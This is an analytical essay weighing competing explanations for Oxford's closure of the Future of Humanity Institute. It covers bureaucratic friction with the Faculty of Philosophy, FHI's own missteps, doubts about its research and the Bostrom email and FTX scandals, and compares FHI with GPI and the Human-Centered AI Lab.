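FHI's administrators had a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. According to Sandberg, it took that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account at the Faculty, after the funder and the University had both approved it. Carrick Flynn, who worked on FHI's operations, confirmed the figure in an online discussion of Sandberg's report and said he had dealt with the emails himself. This is one case, presumably a bad one, and without a count from another Oxford research group it can't show that the Faculty treated FHI worse than anyone else.

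Hiring caused more serious trouble. Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, a severe handicap for an institute that wanted computer scientists and biologists as well as philosophers. It also struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic career. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that FHI had once lost a recruit because the Faculty was slow.

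In another example, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a Covid-19 forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to extend it worldwide to warn of a second. A philanthropic funder offered to pay. The University would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit meant to spend it on outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

Bostrom attributed all this to a difference in culture. He said the Faculty would hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retired forty years later, hire someone else to teach ancient philosophy. FHI wanted to change its subjects as the world changed. The Faculty might disagree with Bostrom's description. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said less mockingly that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

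Every former staff member whom Ough interviewed believed that the Faculty had designed the freeze and other measures to throttle FHI. These staff could observe the measures but had to guess at the Faculty's motive. An academic with links to the Faculty told Ough that paperwork had killed the institute, which is an accusation of inefficiency rather than malice.

A brainstorming session in 2019, before the freeze, is better evidence that the staff's complaint was sincere. Staff listed threats to FHI's survival in a shared document, where they could vote on one another's suggestions. One participant told Ough that many people had proposed some version of "administrative headwinds", and that some had specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. The staff therefore can't have invented the problem in 2024 to excuse the closure.

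### FHI's own conduct

Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI neglected university politics and made "serious missteps" in its messages to other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take them. It also kept its informal structure too long as it grew.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years from 2011 and became the founding executive director of its sister institute in Cambridge, is much harsher. He thinks Bostrom's poor handling of the Faculty was probably the main cause of the closure. He recalls that when he arrived, his colleagues regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting the administrator once a month to explain what FHI wanted to do. Nearly all of it was possible if FHI followed the right process or told the right person. The administrator later worked on Easter Monday to help a researcher's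 wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

This story is more informative than the 308 emails, because the Faculty's rules stayed the same and only FHI's behaviour changed. But it took place several years before the freeze, and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that by the end both sides may have been too resentful for the same approach to work. Flynn, who was at FHI by 2017, concluded that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". He and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree, perhaps partly because they knew the Faculty at different times.

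FHI also irritated the University in small ways. Its staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and failed to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges. None of this would justify closing an institute, but FHI depended on the goodwill of the administrators who had to deal with these problems.

The most damaging criticism from inside FHI came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers and resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that he delegated badly and had little inclination to communicate with staff. Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the University, and that FHI had suffered for it. He sent the letter to Bostrom, FHI's staff and some of its allies, and somebody else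 passed it to the Faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meant but "set us back administratively by about a year".

The letter is strong evidence because Cotton-Barratt wrote it more than two years before the closure, for readers who knew FHI well and could have corrected him. He also did not want to harm the institute, and said in 2024 that he had hoped the letter would improve it.

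In another attempt to change its position, FHI bypassed the Faculty and asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to urge the University's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. The Faculty could easily have seen it as a donor trying to tell Oxford how to run a department.

Senior staff considered other remedies, such as appointing a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom directed the research, or joining one of Oxford's colleges. They discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics, but it fell through. Some suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it, but Ough reports no evidence of this. Senior staff could also have left the university, as the AI governance team did in 2021, but they valued the connection with Oxford too much.

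FHI's employment policy also made the institute easy to close. Sandberg explains that Oxford finds it almost impossible to dismiss people, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 per cent of them. He regards this as one reason for FHI's success. It also let the Faculty empty the institute by declining to renew the contracts.

### Doubts about the research

Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, told Ough that a good part of its work was "of low quality and maybe even harmful". She objects to dividing existential risk into separate threats such as AI, pandemics and climate change, and thinks researchers should study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. She also called Bostrom's leadership autocratic, and said his stubbornness was good in a philosopher but bad in the head of a politically exposed institute.

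A commenter on a forum for effective altruists sympathised with Oxford for a different reason. The commenter wrote that FHI had, by the end, blurred the line between scientific inquiry and activism, and cited a paper proposing a national institute for biological security in Britain. Another commenter replied that social scientists routinely publish policy recommendations, often far more controversial ones, and that a biosecurity proposal during a pandemic was unlikely to have embarrassed the University. The reply is persuasive, at least about that paper.

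Other specialists rated FHI more highly than Cremer did. Seth Baum, of a think tank that studies global catastrophic risks, considers some of FHI's forecasts about AI outdated but told Ough that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their prominence with significant research.

Neither Cremer nor the commenter claimed to know that the Faculty shared their doubts. A don from another department told Ough that the philosophers did not seem to have "much regard" for FHI, but this was an impression and might have been about FHI's manners as much as its papers. If Bowerman was right about what the Faculty valued, its members could have thought FHI's output thin without agreeing with any of Cremer's criticisms.

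### The email and FTX

Neither the Biopolitical Times writer who linked the closure to Bankman-Fried's disgrace nor Émile Torres has first-hand knowledge of Oxford's reasons. Torres's charge of eugenics was aimed at longtermist ideas and came fifteen months before FHI closed.

Bostrom, by contrast, asked the University directly whether his email had played a part. He told Ough that the University said it had not, and that its stated reason for the closure was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this. That is weak confirmation, since Oxford didn't answer Ough's other questions either. Both parties also had reason to prefer this account. Bostrom would not want his email to be the cause, and Oxford had cleared him only months before the Faculty decided against renewing the contracts.

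The stated reason is at least consistent with Sandberg's complaint that the Faculty had limited capacity for hiring. But FHI was much smaller in 2023 than at its peak, so it should have been easier to manage, though it had lost administrators as well as researchers. Tanya Singh, who sometimes worked 22 hours a day running its operations, left in June 2022, and the Faculty lent FHI a part-time replacement who covered a fraction of her hours.

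Whatever anyone's motives were, the email also harmed FHI because Oxford forbade Bostrom to contact his colleagues during the inquiry. Ough was told that when they asked the University about the institute's future, it refused to speak to them because this was a matter for the director. As a result, nobody could negotiate for FHI for about seven months.

### The order of events

The Faculty imposed a freeze in 2020 and refused to renew contracts in late 2023. The table shows which events in each explanation of these decisions happened early enough to influence them.

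| Explanation | Before the freeze | Between the freeze and the non-renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucracy and culture | Relations worsen from 2018; staff fear a hiring freeze in 2019 | AI governance team leaves in 2021 |
| FHI's conduct | Friction with administrators from 2011 or earlier | Cotton-Barratt's letter reaches the Faculty after August 2021 |
| Doubts about the research | No dated event | No dated event |
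| Scandal | None | FTX collapses in late 2022; Bostrom publishes the email in January 2023 |

The scandals came too late to explain the freeze, but they could have influenced the non-renewal, which came about a year after FTX failed and a few months after the inquiry ended. But Oxford was reconsidering FHI's position earlier than that. One person who discussed the closure online said they had been consulted, before the controversies over Bostrom, in a review of the institute's place in the university and the options for it. They said the relationship was already "highly dysfunctional" by then.

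Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, as the new rules and procedures accumulated. His next organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, registered as a company in August 2023, before the Faculty announced its decision on the contracts, so somebody close to him was probably already preparing for life outside Oxford.

The most likely explanation is that the Faculty and FHI were in conflict over administration by 2020, with faults on both sides, and that the freeze left the institute too weak to survive. The scandals may have removed any remaining wish to save it. Toby Ord took a similar view at the pub gathering that staff called FHI's wake, describing its closure as "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause.

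### Two other institutes in the same Faculty

The Faculty also housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which studied how to identify and address the world's most pressing problems. GPI employed Will MacAskill, who founded the EA movement with Ord. If ties to EA had been enough for Oxford to close an institute after FTX collapsed, GPI should have been in danger too, yet it was still open when FHI closed. This comparison can't show whether the email contributed to FHI's closure, because the email was Bostrom's alone.

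The survival of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also counts against the idea that the Faculty's bureaucracy would have destroyed any institute of this kind. Ough calls GPI "less zany" than FHI and more academically legible, meaning that other scholars could more easily recognise its work as normal academic work. GPI lists 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures and a training programme that sent economists to leading universities, all of which a philosophy faculty would have known how to value.

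GPI also closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after FHI, which makes the contrast between them less striking than it was when Ough wrote his book. If the Faculty forced GPI to close over a similar administrative dispute, FHI's bad manners mattered less than its critics suppose. The comparison still supports those critics if GPI closed because its funding ended or its leaders moved on.

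Ough's other comparison is with the Human-Centered AI Lab (HAI Lab), which he says Oxford announced within four months of closing FHI. The gap was probably nearer five months, since the HAI Lab lists press coverage from 4 September 2024 and Daily Nous' *New “Human-Centered AI Lab” at Oxford* (2024) followed two days later. The University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford launches Human-Centered AI Lab*, used the phrase "big-picture thinking" about AI, which would also have suited FHI. Ough assumes that Oxford designed the lab as a replacement.

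The Human-Centered AI Lab's main purpose is to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software, whereas FHI studied threats to humanity's survival. The lab's director, Philipp Koralus, was already a member of the Faculty of Philosophy. According to the University of Oxford's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, the lab belongs to the Institute for Ethics in AI, which is part of the Faculty, so it could presumably draw on an existing administration.

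The lab shows that the Faculty had no general objection to AI research, technology money or colleagues from other fields. The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, pays for it, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Philosophy to code* describes a membership that includes engineers and industry veterans. The lab also makes the "operational bandwidth" explanation look incomplete, because a Faculty that could take on a new lab in September had some capacity in April and chose not to use it for FHI.

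### How far to trust the witnesses

Former staff have an interest in blaming Oxford, since FHI's reputation affects their own. They also influenced one another. Sandberg wrote his report with help from colleagues, and Ough relied on that report and on interviews with the same circle, so a story such as the 308 emails gains little credibility from being repeated.

Their criticisms of FHI are more reliable, because most of these witnesses admired the institute and gained nothing by exposing its faults. Sandberg, Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree that it neglected its relationship with the University, although they worked there in different roles and partly at different times. Ó hÉigeartaigh is not entirely detached, since he admits some frustration that Bostrom didn't make better use of his freedom at Oxford, which was far greater than Ó hÉigeartaigh's at Cambridge. But he has praised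 Bostrom's intellectual independence, and he said he spoke up because FHI's supporters were telling a one-sided story.
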